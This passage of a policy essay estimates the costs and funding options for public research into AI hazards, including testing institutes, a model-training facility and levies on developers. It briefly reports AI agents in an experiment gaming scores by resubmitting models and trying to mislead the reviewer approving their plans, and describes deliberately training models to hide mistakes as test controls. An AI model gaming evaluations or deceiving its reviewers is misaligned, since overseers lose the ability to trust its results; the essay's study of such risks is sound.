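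The institute would cost $126 million to $270 million a year, or roughly $500,000 to $1.1 million per employee with everything included. Britain's AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, which is at most about $880,000 per technical employee. It also employs many people in policy and operations, so its spending per employee is lower and probably closer to the low case. But it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and an institute renting its own processors would need a bigger budget to do the same work.

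### A facility that can train models

A facility with 2,000 processors would use 17.5 million processor-hours a year. Those hours would cost $48 million at the low price and $246 million at the high one. The high figure depends heavily on the contract, and would fall to $88 million if the facility could get B300s at Sarı's reserved price.

Two thousand H100s can train a substantial model, though not a current frontier one. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of that. Over 90 days the facility could therefore perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations:

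2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that much computing could train a model of about 230 billion parameters. A full year would give about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, close to outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

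Older models are still useful for hazard research because scientists can build known flaws into them. They might train a model to hide its mistakes in certain situations, then test whether an inspection method detects the flaw. This model would be a positive control, like the rats given estrogen in the bisphenol A research. A method that missed the flaw couldn't be trusted to clear a commercial model.

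With 100 staff and the same security costs as the testing institute, the facility would cost $94 million to $323 million a year. The estimate includes no outside grants, because visiting researchers would get computing time instead.

| Yearly cost, $ million | 50 professors and teams | Testing institute | Training facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25–37 | 75–125 | 30–50 |
| Processors | 10–49 | 12–61 | 48–246 |
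| Model access | 5–15 | 5–20 | – |
| Secure facilities | – | 16–28 | 16–28 |
| Outside grants | – | 18–36 | – |
| Total, before rounding the parts | 39–102 | 126–270 | 94–323 |

### Would AI agents make research cheaper?

Staff account for 60 percent of the testing institute's budget in the low case, and AI agents can now do some of their work for much less. Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude agents try to fix a fault, such as deception or flattery, in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on one H200 and checked its score before trying again. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so a run of the maximum 48 hours cost at most $960 in fees, plus about $1,100 for processors at Sarı's price if all five ran without a break.

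Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts.

Other work costs more per hour. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, 800 hours of agent research cost about $18,000 in fees and model training, or $22 an hour. Even at that rate, an agent could spend almost seven hours on a task that takes a person one hour and still cost less.

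In the low case, replacing 100 of the testing institute's 250 staff with agents would save $30 million in pay. The agents would cost $4.4 million if they worked as fast as people, or $22 million if they took five times as long. The institute's total cost would therefore fall from $126 million to between $100 million and $118 million. This saving is smaller than one would expect from the hourly rates because the institute would still need its building, processors and grants.

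An institute would also be tempted to run far more agents than the number of people they replaced. A thousand agents working around the clock at $22 an hour would cost $193 million a year, more than everything else in the low case combined. Cheap research labor may therefore raise the amount a good institute could usefully spend.

The agents did well on faults that researchers already knew how to measure, but a lot of hazard research starts before anyone has a measure. For example, no score would have led an agent from radiochemistry to the ozone layer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Such errors could lead a testing institute to declare a dangerous model safe.

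Somebody also has to check whether the agents cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and more determined ones might be harder to catch.

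Using agents would also make a public institute depend on the companies it studies. Both experiments came from Anthropic. An institute that ran on Claude would be examining Anthropic's product with that same product, at a price Anthropic controls. Agents built on open-weight models would avoid this but would be somewhat less capable. An institute could also have one company's agents test another company's models, and keep enough human staff to continue working if a developer closed the institute's account.

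### Ozone, environmental health and the developers

The low case is within the range of what the United States has paid for hazard research before. In 2026 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices, NASA's upper atmosphere program cost about $70 million to $100 million a year in the early 1980s. That excludes the satellites, and the money Congress gave to develop them in the 1970s would be about $630 million now.

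| Program or proposal | Approximate cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|
| NASA upper atmosphere program, fiscal 1976 | $43 million a year |
| The same program in the early 1980s, without satellites | $70–100 million a year |
| Flights into the ozone hole, 1987 | $30–45 million in total |
| CFC makers' research program, 1985 | $5–6 million a year |
| IFP's "limited" American testing center | $26 million a year |
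| IFP's center with all its assigned tasks | At least $84 million a year |
| Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences | $900 million a year |
| All three kinds of AI capacity | $260–695 million a year |

Published proposals for the American center are mostly smaller than the 250-person institute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, priced the center's assignments one by one. Its "limited" version of the center would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. IFP also found that the center had about $15 million to spend in fiscal 2026, more than its $10 million appropriation, because of a loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covers only two years. The appropriation has been level for three years, FedScoop reports, while the models have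 changed greatly.

Some proposals describe a new institution without giving its cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research center sponsored by the Commerce Department. The center would have more freedom in hiring than an ordinary agency, and its tasks would include both finding AI security risks and promoting the adoption of American AI abroad. Combining those tasks would repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, whatever the center's budget.

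Even the high case is small compared with what AI companies spend. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, ten times the high case, and developers have expanded greatly since. Public scientists don't need to match this. Patterson's laboratory cost a tiny fraction of what the oil industry spent making and selling gasoline, yet it was enough to find the lead. But Patterson didn't have to buy his samples from the industry or build a refinery to understand them, while AI researchers may have to buy access to companies' models or train their own.

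### Who could pay without taking control?

Congress could afford any of these programs, but it decides their funding every year, and the White House has lately withheld money that Congress had approved. Britain's science department, DSIT, has allocated the country's AI institute £60 million a year until 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26. This lets the institute hire people for longer than a year, though a later government could change the plan. With inflation at 2.5 percent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy only what about £54 million bought in 2025/26.

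An endowment is the best protection for a salary because, once a university owns it, neither the donor nor a hostile official can easily take it back. About 11 percent of what American colleges distribute under their endowment spending policies, or roughly $3 billion a year, goes to endowed faculty positions. The 50 new posts would cost $13 million to $24 million a year, less than 1 percent of that amount.

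A donor can still influence the work at the start, by writing a narrow description of the post or asking for a say in who gets it. A chair in "the benefits of AI" would be of little use to a hazard researcher. The gift agreement should name a broad subject, provide for tenure, and leave every appointment to the university. Public money could go into endowments too. North Carolina has a state fund that matches private gifts for distinguished professorships, and a one-time appropriation would not depend on the next year's budget.

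Endowments are poorly suited to funding computing, because processor prices can rise by half in under two years while the payout barely changes. They are also exposed to the stock market, so a crash in AI shares could shrink both payouts and donations.

A levy on AI developers could fund research on the hazards they create, much as nuclear plants pay for their regulator. Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and the commission then recovers most of it through fees on the companies it licenses, which owe the fees even when they dislike its inspection reports.

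The industry still has some influence despite the fees. A 2019 law capped the annual charge for each operating reactor, after years of complaints about cost. Drug companies have more leverage over the Food and Drug Administration. They have paid fees toward its drug reviews since 1992, but the law authorizing the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry, which gives the companies a regular chance to ask for something in return.

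An AI levy should copy the nuclear arrangement, with a rate fixed in law and no expiry date. If the leading developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.27 percent would pay for the testing institute even in the high case. Congress could base the levy on revenue or on the computing used in training. The second option would put more of the burden on the companies building the strongest models. Congress would also need to let the institute spend the money without a new appropriation each year. Otherwise, the White House could withhold it like any other funds. A reserve would help, since revenue might collapse while dangerous models remained in use.

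The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980, traditionally with about half its money from the EPA and half from the car industry. A committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees the research. A separate committee, which had no part in choosing it, reviews the results and publishes a commentary alongside them. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit its sponsors.

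Its best-known test came from the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, was 26 percent higher than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this research when it proposed strict limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

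Harvard instead asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and Harvard gave the team its records. The team first checked samples of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations and got 28 percent, compared with Harvard's 26. The link between pollution and deaths remained when the team tried other statistical methods and added factors that the Harvard group had left out, though it was stronger among people with less education. In a second, larger study that the team also reanalyzed, sulfur dioxide was associated with deaths too, so fine particles might not have been the only cause.

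The reanalysis, published in 2000, made it hard to argue that Harvard had fabricated or miscalculated the result, though the political dispute continued. Public scientists had produced the finding, and an institute partly funded by carmakers had confirmed it. A similar institute for AI could reanalyze a disputed safety test and examine confidential data that a developer would never give to a critic.

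The institute would be hard to copy for AI because its two sponsors wanted different things. The EPA needed evidence for regulation and the carmakers wanted to avoid unnecessary rules, so each had a reason to watch the other. The American government and the country's AI developers both want American AI to succeed, so a joint institute for AI would need a third sponsor with other interests, such as a foundation, an insurers' association or a foreign government. It would also have to work faster, because the reanalysis took about three years and an AI company would replace a model several times in that period.

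### Access that money can't buy

The cost model's price for access to AI models applies only to released products. For anything else, including records of how agents behave in customers' ordinary work, a tester needs the developer's consent, whatever the budget.

More computing is only a partial substitute for access to companies' models. Researchers could use the training facility to learn how a model comes to hide mistakes and whether a given test would detect it, but not whether a particular company's newest model does so. Doubling the budget would produce better models for them to study, but these would still be several years behind the companies' newest ones.

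Legal access would cost very little compared with the processors. A law could let public testers examine a developer's strongest models before release and during internal use, with safeguards removed where the test requires it. It could also create the safe harbor for good-faith testers and set a deadline for publishing results. Testers would need lawyers and secure rooms, and the estimate already covers the rooms.

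Without such a law, the testing institute would lose the most. Its $126 million to $270 million a year would pay for a large staff that could begin its most important work only when a developer agreed to it. The professors would lose the least, since they can do a lot with open-weight models and can choose questions that fit their access.
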